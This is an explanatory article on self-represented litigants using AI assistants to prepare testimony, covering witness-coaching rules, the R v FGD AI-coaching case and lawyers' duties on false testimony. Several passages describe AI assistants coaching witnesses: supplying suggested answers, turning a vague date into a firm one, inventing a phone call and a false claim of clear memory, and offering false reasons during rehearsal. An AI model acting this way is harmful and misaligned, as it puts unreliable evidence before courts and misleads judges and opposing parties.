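# Self-represented litigants using AI assistants to prepare their own testimony

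## What is testimony when you have no lawyer, and where does AI come in?

A self-represented litigant is a party who conducts a court case without a lawyer. American courts call such a person "pro se" and English courts a "litigant in person". The litigant has to argue what the law requires and why the judge should decide in their favour, and also has to tell the court what happened. Lawyers call the arguments submissions and the account of events testimony. Testimony is evidence, so a judge can base a finding of fact on it, but not on submissions.

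Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people without lawyers have had help with both their testimony and their legal submissions from AI assistants, meaning general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and legal tools built on the same kind of model. Most public attention has gone to the submissions, because assistants have put court decisions in them that do not exist. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025), a column in an online legal magazine, listed 17 Canadian cases in which self-represented litigants had filed problematic authorities of this kind, 11 of them from the previous three months. A judge can easily look up a cited decision, but when an assistant rewrites a party's account of a quarrel in a kitchen, the judge may have little to check it against.

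### Advocate and witness in one person

When a party has a lawyer, the two roles are easy to tell apart because the lawyer asks questions and the client answers them from the witness box. A party without a lawyer does both, sometimes in the same sentence. In "I paid the rent in March, so the landlord has no case," the first half is testimony, which the other side may question the speaker about, and the second half is a submission, or legal argument. If the party mentions the March payment only in a closing speech, then on a strict view the court has no evidence of it.

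Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.22 Self-Represented Party* (2019), a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, the judge tells jurors that a self-represented party's opening statement, questions and closing argument are not evidence, and that they should treat the party's testimony like any other witness's. Small-claims, family and housing cases mostly have no jury, so the judge alone separates the party's testimony from the rest of what they say.

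The *Equal Treatment Bench Book*, the Judicial College's handbook for judges in England and Wales, warns that some self-represented litigants do not realise they must give evidence, and so never prepare a statement. Others start giving their own evidence when they should be questioning an opposing witness. The word "submissions" is likely to mean nothing to them, so the handbook suggests that judges describe it as a last chance to tell the court why they should win. It also notes that after hostile questioning, a lawyer can ask the client further questions to clear up a bad answer, while a litigant without a lawyer gets only a chance to add any extra thoughts at the end. The handbook gives no figures for how often any of this happens, and its guidance is drawn from judges' experience.

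Some tribunals try to prevent parties from confusing argument with evidence. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims in British Columbia, tells parties not to submit arguments as evidence. This is sound advice, but parties can follow it only if they already know the difference.

### The words a court uses

Testimony can be oral or written. An affidavit is a written statement that the witness swears is true in front of an authorised person. A witness who prefers a non-religious promise can affirm instead. English civil courts more often use a witness statement, which needs no oath. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*, part of those courts' procedural rules, a witness statement stands in for what the witness would say aloud. It must be in the witness's own words "if practicable" and include an account of how it was prepared. The examples given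 are a face-to-face meeting, a telephone call and an interpreter, which all involve another person.

A witness statement ends with a statement of truth, in which the witness declares that they believe the facts in the statement are true and acknowledges the penalty for dishonesty. Anyone who makes a false statement "without an honest belief in its truth" can be fined or imprisoned for contempt of court. Perjury, an older and more serious crime, is knowingly giving false evidence under oath on a point that matters to the case. American courts often accept a declaration, which the witness signs under penalty of perjury without taking an oath.

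Both offences depend on what the witness believed. Someone who honestly misremembers a date has committed no crime. A party who signs a software-written page without reading it closely is in a more awkward position, because they have declared a belief in facts they never considered.

In cross-examination, the other side questions a witness to test their account. The judge uses the answers, and how well the account fits the documents, to assess the witness's credibility, which is how far to believe them. Weight, by contrast, is how much a piece of evidence counts in the decision once the court has admitted it. A truthful passer-by who saw a collision from two hundred metres away in the rain may be entirely credible, yet their evidence may carry little weight. Slaw describes a British Columbia fencing dispute in which a party offered ChatGPT's opinion that two emails came from the same device.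 The adjudicator called the information "unreliable at best" and gave it no weight.

### How the account reaches the judge

How much of this vocabulary a litigant meets depends on the court. In the County Court of England and Wales, the small claims track takes most disputes worth up to £10,000. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the rules for that track, hearings are informal and the strict rules of evidence do not apply. The judge need not take evidence on oath and may limit cross-examination. The Ministry's *Practice Direction 27A* adds that the hearing is generally in the judge's own room and that the judge may question every witness before anyone else does. The line between testimony and submissions nearly disappears, because the party answers questions and the judge picks out the facts.

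On the small claims track, parties need written statements only if the judge orders them. In deciding whether to do so, the judge considers the sum at stake and whether the parties have lawyers. Advicenow's public guide, *Witness statements and expert reports*, explains that two litigants in person with a simple, low-value dispute may not have to write any. Part 27 also excludes nearly all the general rules on evidence, so the requirement that a statement be in the witness's own words does not seem to bind a small claimant directly. But if a party gives at least seven days' notice that they will not attend and asks for a decision in their absence, the judge has only the documents they have filed for their side of the case.

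Other places run small claims differently. In New South Wales, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Small Claims*, the decision-maker ordinarily reads the statements, hears submissions on them and decides. There is no cross-examination unless someone has directed it beforehand, so a witness may never have to answer the other side's questions about their statement.

Family courts rely even more on written evidence. In the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, the affidavit is the main way to present evidence, and parties have only a limited opportunity to give their account in person. The court's *Preparing an affidavit* says this is because the case moves faster if everyone knows the evidence before the hearing. Unless the court allows more, each party may rely on only one affidavit of their own. For interim orders, which apply until the final decision, that affidavit is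 limited to 25 pages in the court's upper division and 10 in the lower. It should state facts, not opinions, which is hard for someone describing a former partner.

Much of what these affidavits describe took place at home, in front of the two parties and perhaps their children. Children under 18 should not make affidavits unless the court orders otherwise, so the judge often has two contradictory accounts of the same evening and few outside witnesses. It matters a great deal who chose the words. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia acknowledges that preparing one's own affidavit "is often not easy". Legal Aid NSW's *Using AI in family law* advises litigants who use AI that an affidavit must still be in their own words and cover only what they saw, heard or witnessed.

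A tenant facing eviction has a different problem, which is lack of time. Shelter's *Section 8 court hearings*, a housing charity's guide for private tenants in England, describes a County Court hearing of about ten minutes in which the landlord's representative speaks first and the judge then invites the tenant to respond. The tenant may need to cover how much rent they owe, why they fell behind, what they can pay each month, and whether the landlord ignored repairs or harassed them. Some of this is testimony, some is an offer, and some could form the basis of a legal defence, but there is no time in the hearing to say which is which.

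Free advisers at court can help. Shelter's *What really happens at housing court duty* follows one who has five minutes with a client in tears. The adviser must first establish how much rent the client owes, because above a certain level of arrears the judge had no choice but to order possession, but the client had begun her story with something else. The landlords' association NRLA found, in a set of these hearings, that most claims by represented landlords succeeded, and that almost all the winners also recovered legal fees, usually £1,000 to £2,000. These results show what tenants risk, but they are weak evidence that representation made the difference, since arrears in several of the cases exceeded £10,000 and those landlords would probably have won anyway.

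### Six uses of an AI assistant

A litigant can use an AI assistant at almost any point in this process. Most uses fall into six types, listed here from least to most influence on the evidence. The examples follow an imaginary tenant who is suing a former landlord for a deposit.

1. Explaining procedure. The tenant uploads a notice from the court and asks what it requires and by when.
2. Ordering facts. The tenant pastes in text messages, bank entries and rough notes, and asks for a dated timeline.
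3. Drafting. The tenant types "I cleaned the place and he still kept the money" and asks for a witness statement.
4. Strengthening a draft. The tenant asks how to make the statement more convincing, and "I think I did the oven" becomes "I thoroughly cleaned the oven on the morning of 30 June".
5. Rehearsing with suggested answers. The assistant plays the landlord's lawyer, asks why there are no photographs, and then offers a better reply than the one the tenant gave.
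6. Prompting during the hearing. The judge asks a question over video, and the tenant reads the answer from a second screen.

Further down the list, more of the evidence comes from somewhere other than the witness's memory. Explaining a court notice doesn't change the tenant's account of the flat. Making a timeline involves choosing what to include, and the assistant may add a date that the tenant never gave. Drafting adds vocabulary and often the connecting details that make a paragraph read smoothly. In the oven example, the tenant mentioned the oven, but the software added "thoroughly" and the date, and removed the doubt expressed by "I think". Rehearsal affects the spoken answers, which are the judge's main way of testing the written evidence. With live prompting, the judge may no longer be hearing the witness's recollection at all.

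The ranking is rough, because a wrong date in a timeline can do more harm than a light polish of a finished draft, and one conversation can move through four of these uses in ten minutes. Even an explanation may bias the account if it comes first. A tenant who has just learned that landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear may start to remember the carpet as more worn than it was. Countries differ in where their law draws the line between legitimate preparation and coaching, which is forbidden influence on the content of evidence.

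Public legal-help sites already recommend some of these uses. The California Courts of Appeal's *Using AI for Your Court Case?* says AI may be able to explain the steps in a case and draft court papers. OregonLawHelp's *Can I Use ChatGPT in My Court Case?* includes prompts to copy for explaining a form, preparing for a hearing and writing a statement to the judge, and says AI works well for practising what to say. It also advises against relying on AI to draft court filings, which seems slightly at odds with the rest of its advice.

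One of its prompts asks for a short, respectful statement explaining that a debt is too old to collect. This submission depends on testimony, because the argument works only if the last payment fell before a certain date, and only the party or a bank record can supply that date. The prompt does not mention it. An assistant without the date may ask for it, leave a blank or write something plausible. The companion guide, OregonLawHelp's *Using AI in a Family Court Case*, has a similar prompt for a statement on why a parenting plan is best for a child. That prompt also leaves out facts about the family that the argument will need. Both guides tell readers to check that the result is true and to change the wording so that it sounds like them.

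The most important use depends on the court. In an Australian family case, drafting and strengthening are likely to matter most, since the affidavit is most of the evidence the judge will get. Rehearsal matters more for someone bringing a small claim in England, who has to answer the judge's own questions and will get little help from a polished statement. The tenant with ten minutes may benefit more from putting the facts in order, as the duty adviser was doing in her five minutes, than from everything else on the list.

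Nobody knows how many people do each of these things. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 51.4% of respondents to an intake survey by Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project had used AI tools to help represent themselves. Respondents had looked for help online, so they may use AI more than others do, but the project's director suspects under-reporting because some seem unsure what counts as AI. The figure does not separate testimony from submissions. The closest evidence on testimony is from Steven Hinkley, a judge of the Alberta Court of Justice, who told Mach that affidavits from people without lawyers now show some organisation, but that those people have no better command of their cases than before. This is consistent with people mostly using AI for ordering and drafting, but those uses are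 also easier to see in a finished affidavit. Strengthening is much harder to spot, and rehearsal leaves nothing in the court file.

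## When does preparing to testify become coaching?

American lawyers openly rehearse their witnesses, but English barristers may not rehearse a witness at all. Both countries ban coaching but define it differently. In the US it means, roughly, helping a witness to say something false, while in England a lawyer can be coaching even if everything the witness says is true.

### The American position

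The main recent guidance is the American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023), usually cited as Formal Opinion 508. It interprets model rules for lawyers, and each state's own rules take priority over it. The opinion treats witness preparation as part of a lawyer's job, and failing to prepare a witness would, in many situations, breach the duties of competence and diligence.

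The committee says a lawyer may ask what the witness remembers, use documents to refresh that memory, and go over the witness's account in light of what others are expected to say. The lawyer may also identify likely lines of cross-examination, suggest words that make the witness's meaning clearer, give advice on clothes, and tell the witness not to guess.

That list omits rehearsal, but the Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers, an influential summary of American law on which the committee relies, approves it. Berger (2013) notes this in *The Ethical Preparation of Witnesses* and uses a road collision to explain the rule on wording. The lawyer may suggest either "accident" or "crash" if both are accurate, but may not suggest a word that changes the facts.

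Small changes in wording can substantially change testimony. In an example from training slides from the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2017), a witness says that something happened "several times, maybe two or three". The lawyer replies, "So what you are really saying is", and goes on to describe a client who was being severely beaten and stabbed his attacker in response, so the witness only has to say yes.

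A lawyer may not advise or help a witness to testify falsely, and a lawyer can do either without asking for a lie. The committee allows a lawyer to tell a witness that "I do not recall" is a proper answer when it is true, but not that "The less you recall the better". Its opinion opens with a scene from the television western *Deadwood*, in which a lawyer is defending a man who shot Wild Bill Hickok in front of a full saloon. The lawyer asks whether Hickok ever killed one of the man's relatives, possibly a brother in Abilene, and after some thought the man starts to remember such a brother.

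The committee admits that nobody has settled how far a lawyer may script otherwise truthful testimony. One federal court in California called it unacceptable for a lawyer, especially a prosecutor, to direct a witness to use particular words. A federal court in Illinois decided that question-and-answer scripts were not prohibited coaching.

In *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Bright* (1993), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how hard a lawyer may push a witness. Two lawyers for a government agency that was suing over the running of a Dallas savings bank interviewed Barbara Erhart, a former senior executive there, and drafted an affidavit for her. The draft included some statements that she had not made to them but that they believed were true. They warned her of this and told her to read the draft very carefully.

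Erhart made corrections. The lawyers then asked her to reword some of them to make the defendants seem more directly involved, and they showed her other evidence and argued with her assumptions. She refused to make those changes because she had no personal knowledge of what they wanted her to say. They put her corrections into a new draft, she made a few more changes, and she signed the third version. She once described one of the lawyers as "almost like browbeating me", though she later denied in court that they had harassed her.

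The trial judge thought the lawyers had tried to manufacture evidence and barred both from practising before him. The appeal judges reversed this. They held that asking a witness to swear to something known to be false is misconduct, but that a lawyer may try to persuade her, "even aggressively", that her first version is incomplete or inaccurate. They gave weight to the fact that the lawyers had pointed out their additions and let Erhart sign only what she agreed with. She also knew they were on one side of the case and was in touch with lawyers on the other.

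A litigant drafting with an AI assistant may have none of this protection. The assistant can add a detail without giving a source or a warning, and it doesn't seem like an opponent to argue with. The litigant is also less likely to resist than Erhart was, because the litigant hopes to win and she was not a party.

*The Ethics of Witness Coaching* (Wydick, 1995) divides coaching into three grades. In Grade One, the lawyer openly asks for testimony that the lawyer knows is false. Wydick's example is a lawyer who tells a friendly eyewitness that it would help if two people had been less than 100 yards apart, and asks whether the witness can oblige. In Grade Two, the lawyer makes the same request through hints. In Grade Three, the conversation changes the witness's story even though the lawyer does not knowingly seek anything false. Wydick accepted that Grade Three coaching could mislead a court,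 but did not think it was grounds for discipline or prosecution.

Goldman and Winegardner (2009), in *The Anti-False Testimony Principle and the Fundamentals of Ethical Preparation*, think Wydick's account is too lenient. Under it, a lawyer could say "I don't care whether it's true" and escape blame, because the lawyer does not know that the testimony is false. They argue that a lawyer may suggest a change only if the lawyer reasonably believes it is true, and must make sure that the witness believes it too.

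They also describe a case that the three grades do not cover well. A lawyer in an asbestos claim persuades a worker with a hazy memory that he saw cartons of the defendant's product on the factory floor. The lawyer is acting dishonestly, but the worker is not, because he now believes he saw them. He will probably hold up better under cross-examination than a liar would.

### The English position

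The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005). It followed a riot in February 2002 at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre run by Group 4. The prosecution relied largely on evidence from the company's custody officers, and solicitors acting for Group 4 had arranged training for some of them. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025), the training included a mock exercise closely resembling the facts of the case. The trial judge told the jury that the training was improper, but they still convicted Momodou and Limani.

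The appeal judges upheld the convictions but banned witness training for criminal trials. They distinguished it from familiarisation, which prepares a witness for the process of testifying without addressing the content of the evidence. A witness may learn the layout of the courtroom, who will speak and in what order, and the need to listen to the question. In a 2008 comparison of the two countries in the State Bar of Arizona's magazine, Richard Alcorn noted that English witnesses may even practise being cross-examined, if the exercise uses facts unlike those of any case in which they are likely to testify.

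The judges reasoned that an honest witness in training may sense that part of their account does not fit what others are saying, or is "not quite what is required". The witness may then shift the emphasis towards a version that seems more accurate or better remembered, perhaps without noticing. A dishonest witness, they said, will quickly work out how to "improve" the story. The judges thought both dangers existed even in one-to-one training with someone unconnected to the case. They accepted that neither was inevitable, but considered the risk constant and so banned the practice outright.

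American lawyers defend witness preparation. Berger quotes US Supreme Court Justice Stevens's observation that even the most honest witness may recall overlooked details after reflection. Small, in *The Ethics of Witness Preparation*, argues that preparation levels the field between a witness and an experienced questioner. Alcorn is less sure, and asks whether an answer rehearsed repeatedly in a lawyer's suggested words still fairly reflects what the witness remembers. The disagreement is over whether a court can tell afterwards if preparation recovered a memory or replaced it. American law mostly relies on cross-examination to reveal this, but the *Momodou* judges preferred not to risk it failing.

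Lawyers sometimes overstate how clearly *Momodou* applies outside the criminal courts. The law firm Dechert says it applies equally in civil cases. But *within boundaries*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, notes only that a civil judge had referred to it without disapproval, and a 2021 commentary from Bermuda describes an appeal court that resisted applying it absolutely to civil proceedings. This uncertainty hardly matters for barristers, though most people in small claims don't have one. The Bar Council's *Witness Preparation guidance November 2025* (2025), which covers criminal, civil and family work, repeats the professional rule that barristers must not "rehearse, practise with or coach a witness" on their evidence.

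### *R v FGD*: 24 questions with suggested answers

In *R v FGD* (June 2026), the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a witness who had prepared with AI. The witness was the complainant in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, and the prosecution called no one else. As a witness, the complainant was not a self-represented party, and professional lawyers ran the case on both sides.

The AI use came out almost by chance. In cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time on the evening in question. After court, the complainant searched their cloud storage and returned the next day with screenshots. When the prosecution asked to put these before the jury, the defence asked for a full download of the complainant's phone. The recorder, a part-time judge, ordered one and adjourned the trial for some days.

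The download produced two documents containing a summary of what the complainant remembered, followed by 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers, under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity". The complainant explained, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court." In a warm tone, the assistant first checked how the complainant was and advised having someone nearby. Before asking the first question, it had already judged the account, promising to pull everything together "so that you can see how strong and consistent your account actually is".

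The defence argued that no amount of cross-examination could now separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. The recorder was satisfied that this was coaching, "whether or not done by AI or someone else". The prosecutor seemed to concede that the trial could not go on, and the recorder saw no remedy. He stayed (halted) the proceedings on the ground that a fair trial had become impossible.

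The prosecution appealed with a new barrister, who did not dispute that the documents were a form of forbidden coaching but argued that the trial process could have dealt with it. He said the recorder could have allowed the defence more time, started again with a new jury, or given the jury the documents and recalled the complainant to answer questions about them. The defence replied that the suggested answers concerned the central evidence, so no jury could judge how much they had influenced it.

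The appeal judges reversed the stay and ordered a retrial because a stay is a last resort and they could not tell which alternatives the recorder had considered. They also relied on the order of events. The complainant had texted friends at the time and had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently some years before the trial and long before using AI. If so, the AI could have influenced only the answers in cross-examination, which a jury could compare with the documents.

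The judges added that witness training is dangerous partly because it usually happens in private, so nobody can discover exactly what the trainer suggested. Here, everything the AI "coach" had provided was on record and could go before the jury. This is an advantage over a human coach, but a limited one. The court had the assistant's text but not the complainant's prompts, and "help me stay calm" is a very different request from "help me sound certain". Finding the documents also took a search of the whole phone, and the breadth of that search troubled the judges. Whether an opponent in a civil case could obtain such a record is a separate question.

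The judgment ends with a warning that coaching "by any means" is not permitted, and that all witnesses, for the prosecution or the defence, "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence. In an extreme case, the court might have to consider excluding evidence. Complainants in sexual cases also risk a more intrusive search of their online lives.

This warning is wider than the facts required. Read literally, it would discourage a nervous witness from asking a chatbot where to stand, the sort of question familiarisation allows. Because both sides accepted that the documents were coaching, the judges heard no argument about whether a person can coach themselves with software. *R v FGD* is good authority on what a criminal court should do once it has found coaching, but weaker on what counts as coaching.

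### Preparing yourself

Most of these rules bind lawyers. Wydick's definition of coaching covers only conduct "by a lawyer". According to Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial*, an article in the Queensland Law Society's magazine, Australian conduct rules forbid solicitors from advising a witness what answers to give, but no Australian court has yet ruled on a witness who rehearsed with a chatbot. An AI assistant has no law licence that a regulator could revoke. The litigant can be punished for lying, but these professional rules do not stop them from preparing.

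A ban on preparing would make little sense. Anyone may lawfully think over what happened, check a diary and practise saying it in front of a mirror. Self-represented litigants have to do more than this. The judges in *Momodou* based their ban on coaching on the principle that one witness should not see another's statement, but a party without a lawyer has to read the other side's statements in order to answer them. They also have to find out what the law requires them to prove and guess what the other side will ask. This is an advocate's work, and they can't do it without also preparing themselves as a witness.

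The English rule cannot apply in full to self-represented litigants, but the reasons for it still can. The judges wanted evidence that was, as far as practicable, "uninfluenced by what anyone else has said", and an honest person can gradually shift their account towards a suggested version, whether it came from a solicitor or a chatbot. Proctor cites the New South Wales chief justice, Andrew Bell, for the similar view that if a lawyer may not improperly reformulate a witness's evidence, AI should not help to do it either. Unlike practising in front of a mirror, using an assistant can add words, reasons and sometimes facts to the account. For someone preparing alone, it seems more useful to ask where the content came from than whether they practised.

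Another reason the American categories fit badly is that Grades One and Two both require a lawyer who knows that the testimony is false. An assistant usually has only the litigant's side of the story, so it has no independent way to check a new detail. Most of what it does would therefore fall into Grade Three, which Wydick thought was beyond discipline. If the litigant swears to a detail they know is wrong, perjury and contempt already cover that. The case is harder when the litigant isn't sure and lets the detail stand.

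Goldman and Winegardner's stricter duty would cover this, but it depends on a lawyer who checks that the witness really believes the change. Litigants without a lawyer have to check this themselves. Berger reproduces a test that Wydick devised for lawyers, and two of its steps would work quite well for prompts. The litigant would ask whether there is a legitimate reason for the question, and whether this is the way of asking it that is least likely to harm the testimony. "Which dates are missing from my account?" passes both steps, while "Make my dates sound certain" does not.

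### How "early March" becomes "3 March"

Suppose a tenant is claiming compensation because a landlord was slow to repair a leaking ceiling. The tenant remembers reporting the leak "in early March", but the landlord says the first call came on 20 March. The tenant uses an AI assistant in each of the six ways, from explanation to live prompting. The conduct rules for lawyers do not bind the assistant, so it is fair to compare each use with what those rules would let a lawyer do.

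The tenant starts by asking how such claims work, and learns that the amount may depend on how long the landlord knew about the leak. Both countries allow this. Berger cites American ethics guidance that a lawyer may explain the law even before hearing the client's facts, unless the lawyer believes this is helping to create false evidence. The tenant still says "early March", but now has a reason to hope the date was very early in the month.

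Next, the tenant uploads some messages and asks for a timeline. In one, sent to a sister on 3 March, the tenant complains that the ceiling is dripping. The assistant writes "3 March: tenant reports leak". The date enters the account through this mistake, which is easy to miss. The message is evidence that the ceiling was leaking on 3 March, but not that the tenant told the landlord that day. If the message had gone to the landlord, it would support the date well, and the tenant could properly rely on it in either country. With the message as it is, an American lawyer could show it to the tenant and ask whether it brought anything back. Under *Resolution Trust*, the lawyer could probably even propose the date, while making clear that it was a suggestion. The assistant instead presented a guess as a fact, and an English lawyer would object that the tenant never gave that date.

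The tenant then asks for a witness statement based on the timeline, and gets "On 3 March I telephoned my landlord to report the leak." This leaves out the sister's message and adds a telephone call. Lawyers in both countries draft statements for witnesses, so drafting is not itself coaching. The American safeguard is that the witness reads the draft carefully and feels free to cross things out, as Erhart did. The objection to the tenant's draft is stronger in English courts that require a statement in the witness's own words, because "3 March" was never the tenant's phrase.

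When asked to make the statement more convincing, the assistant writes, "I clearly remember telephoning my landlord on the morning of 3 March." An American lawyer could not suggest this sentence, and might have had to stop earlier. The lawyer may suggest clearer words, but this sentence claims a clear memory that the tenant does not have. An English lawyer would object for the same reason. The sentence would be untrue even if phone records later showed a call that morning.

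In rehearsal, the assistant plays the landlord's lawyer and asks how the tenant can be so sure of the date of the call. The tenant hesitates, so the assistant suggests saying, "Because it was two days after I paid my rent." If the rent did go out on 1 March, the bank statement will support that answer, even though the tenant never used the rent payment to remember when the call happened. US rules allow practising the question but not supplying a false reason. An English barrister could not run this session even without suggesting answers, because the questions come from the real case. The two systems differ most here. The script in *R v FGD* was coaching in England, but an American lawyer who wrote out truthful answers for a witness might well go unpunished.

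At a video hearing, the judge asks when the tenant reported the leak, and the tenant reads "3 March" from a second screen. Both systems forbid a lawyer to feed a witness answers this way. The American Bar Association's committee compares secretly texting a witness to passing notes or kicking the witness under the table. It cites an Arizona lawyer who was suspended for 60 days for sending a client instructions by chat during cross-examination.

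The date now appears in the timeline, the statement and the practised answer. These seem to support one another, but all three come from a single message to a sister. The tenant may sincerely believe the date, and researchers have tested whether conversations with AI can affect memory in this way. In *R v FGD* there was a police interview from years earlier for comparison. The tenant may have no such interview, and the words "early March" may be recorded only in the chat.

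The tenant could have dated the call honestly with a slightly clumsier statement: "I told my landlord about the leak in early March. I sent my sister a message about it on 3 March, and I think I rang him around then." A judge can then see what the tenant remembers and what comes from the message, and can ask how well the message supports his memory of the call.

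## How did lawyers keep false testimony out, and how well did it work?

Gatekeeping is the set of checks by which lawyers, who are bound by professional rules, keep testimony they know to be false from reaching the court. Nobody asked the tenant with the leaking ceiling how "early March" had become "3 March". A lawyer would have had several chances to ask, and would have risked their career by presenting the date in court knowing it was wrong. Gatekeeping never kept out all false testimony, because it depended heavily on what the lawyer knew, and lawyers can to some extent control how much they find out.

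### The checks in order

A lawyer starts by questioning the client. *The Perjurious Defendant* (Erickson, 1981) describes American standards under which criminal defence lawyers should probe for every relevant fact without trying to influence the client's answers. The lawyer then compares the account with documents and with what other people say. In the leaking ceiling case, the lawyer might ask for the tenant's phone bill. These two checks can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. The later checks apply only once the lawyer has reason to think the evidence is false.

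At that point the professional rules apply, which in the US are mainly the American Bar Association's Model Rules 3.3 and 3.4(b). Rule 3.4(b) bans lawyers from advising or helping a witness to testify falsely, whether or not the witness is a client. In its opinion on witness preparation, the American Bar Association cites a Georgia case in which the court disbarred a lawyer who had told six witnesses to name a fictitious man, "David Thompson", as a child's father in a paternity dispute.

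Rule 3.3 governs what a lawyer puts before a court. The comments to Nebraska's version, the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, explain the remaining steps. A lawyer who knows that a client plans to lie should first try to dissuade them, which in practice includes warning them about perjury. If that fails, the lawyer must refuse to offer the false evidence, whatever the client wants. If only part of the testimony would be false, the lawyer may still call the client to testify but must not let them give that part.

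If the lawyer learns of the lie only after the client has told it, the lawyer must privately urge the client to correct it. If the client refuses, the lawyer may have to withdraw. If the court does not allow that, or if withdrawing would not undo the harm, the lawyer must tell the court, even if this reveals something the client said in confidence. The duty lasts until the case has ended, including any appeal. According to the comments, the client may feel betrayed, lose the case and face prosecution. But if lawyers could not disclose the lie, a client could order them to keep quiet about it.

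Withdrawing protects the lawyer better than it protects the court. New York Legal Ethics' *Anticipating and Responding to Client Perjury* describes a judgment in which the court noted that the client's next lawyer might be less strict, or might be told less. Withdrawal can also leave a client with no lawyer. *Prevention of False Testimony and Reasonable Remedial Measures* discusses *In re Sealed Case*, in which the court accepted that risk. It let a law firm drop a client who the firm justifiably believed intended to commit perjury, because it preferred "remitting such litigants to their own devices" to making lawyers put their reputations at such a client's disposal. A client left without a lawyer can now take the same story to an AI assistant and omit whatever made the lawyer withdraw.

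### Knowing and suspecting

The model rules define knowing something as having "actual knowledge" of it, though others may infer that knowledge from the circumstances. The Legal Ethics Project, which answers lawyers' questions about the rules, gave this definition to a civil trial lawyer who had several times called clients to testify when their stories seemed implausible but the lawyer could not prove them wrong.

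A lawyer who merely suspects that evidence is false may still offer it. Under Nebraska's comments, lawyers should resolve doubts in the client's favour but may not ignore an obvious falsehood. A lawyer who reasonably believes that evidence is false may also refuse to offer it, unless it is a criminal defendant's testimony. So in small-claims, family and housing cases, a lawyer who doubts a client's story can choose whether to present it.

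According to Erickson, the standards for defence lawyers set a high threshold for knowing that a client planned perjury. Inconsistency in the client's story was not enough by itself. The lawyer needed a clear statement of intent from the client, or evidence from the lawyer's own investigation. But a client's insistence that a statement is true does not always protect the lawyer. The American Bar Association cites a federal court in New York that punished a law firm for letting a client file a false affidavit. The client had maintained that it was true, but "no reasonable lawyer would believe it" given the other evidence the firm had.

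If the tenant tells a lawyer "I rang on the 20th, but let's say the 3rd", the lawyer knows the date is false. If the tenant insists on the 3rd but the phone bill shows no call that day, the lawyer will strongly suspect the date is false and should ask whether the tenant used another phone. If the tenant insists on the 3rd and the bill is missing, the date will probably go into the statement.

### Freedman's three duties

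In a 1966 lecture, the law professor Monroe Freedman argued that criminal defence lawyers cannot do everything these rules require. Freedman (2008) recalls in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* that the lecture led to disbarment proceedings, which were dismissed after four months of hearings and deliberations.

Freedman later called the problem a "trilemma". A lawyer must find out everything that could help the client, keep it confidential, and be candid with the court. The client will hesitate to reveal damaging facts to a lawyer who may have to pass them to a judge, and for the same reason the lawyer may prefer not to ask. Either way, the lawyer knows less, prepares a worse case and has fewer chances to talk the client out of lying. Freedman concluded that candour to the court should give way in criminal defence. If the lawyer could neither dissuade the client nor withdraw without harming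 them, the lawyer should question the client in the normal way and could rely on the false testimony in the closing speech.

Pye (1978), in *The Role of Counsel in the Suppression of Truth*, reports that one of Freedman's reasons was that the perjury would probably reach the court even if the lawyer withdrew. Freedman also thought a lawyer may explain the law to a client who might be tempted to use the explanation to lie, because refusing would penalise less educated defendants. This argument applies at least as strongly to a tenant who asks an AI assistant what a repair claim requires.

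The American Bar Association rejected Freedman's answers in 1971. A draft of its own standards offered a compromise, in which the lawyer lets the defendant tell the false story without the help of questions and does not mention it in closing argument. Some courts required something like this, but most that considered it wanted a stricter rule. Freedman's approach won some support in 1986, when the governors of the D.C. Bar proposed a similar rule, though only for truly urgent circumstances, according to the bar's *Ethics Opinion 234*.

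In *Monroe Freedman's Solution to the Criminal Defense Lawyer's Trilemma Is Wrong* (2006), Gillers replies that clients already understand that lawyers cannot break the law, so the duty of candour need not make them more secretive. He would discipline lawyers who avoid learning the truth rather than change the rule. He also asks why Freedman's solution covers a man facing a $250 fine but not a parent fighting to keep parental rights, since lawyers in civil cases face the same conflict. Neither side has measured whether clients tell their lawyers less because of the duty, and Gillers doubts that anyone could know which rule produces more accurate verdicts.

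Even Freedman would not have let a lawyer rehearse the perjury or suggest how to make it persuasive, so the client would have had to give the false testimony unprepared.

### *Nix v. Whiteside*

The US Supreme Court considered the problem in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), a murder case (opinions on FindLaw). Emanuel Whiteside stabbed Calvin Love during an argument over marijuana and claimed self-defence. He told his court-appointed lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had not seen a gun but was convinced Love had one. Nobody found a gun, and Whiteside's companions had not seen one.

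About a week before the trial, Whiteside said for the first time that he had seen "something metallic" in Love's hand. When the lawyers asked about this, he replied, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead." Robinson told him that if he testified to this, Robinson would have to tell the court he believed it was perjury, and would try to withdraw. Whiteside testified without mentioning a metallic object. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and he later argued that Robinson had deprived him of a fair trial.

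All nine justices ruled against Whiteside. Chief Justice Burger wrote for five of them that a defendant's right to a lawyer does not include a right to help with perjury. The other four agreed only that Whiteside had suffered no legal harm. Justice Brennan dismissed the majority's account of how a lawyer should behave as "pure discourse without force of law", because the states make those rules. Freedman (1988), in *Client Confidences and Client Perjury*, argued that the case also left open how sure a lawyer must be before acting. Justice Stevens's remark that an honest witness may recall more after reflection comes from this case. He was warning lawyers not to assume that every new detail is a lie.

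Besides blocking the lie, Robinson explained that self-defence required only a reasonable belief that Love had a gun nearby, not an actual gun. He then found evidence to support that belief, including that people had seen Love with a sawn-off shotgun on other occasions. This gave Whiteside a better truthful defence to replace the false detail. A rule that only forbids false testimony cannot provide this kind of help, and neither can software that only refuses to write it.

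### What lawyers did in practice

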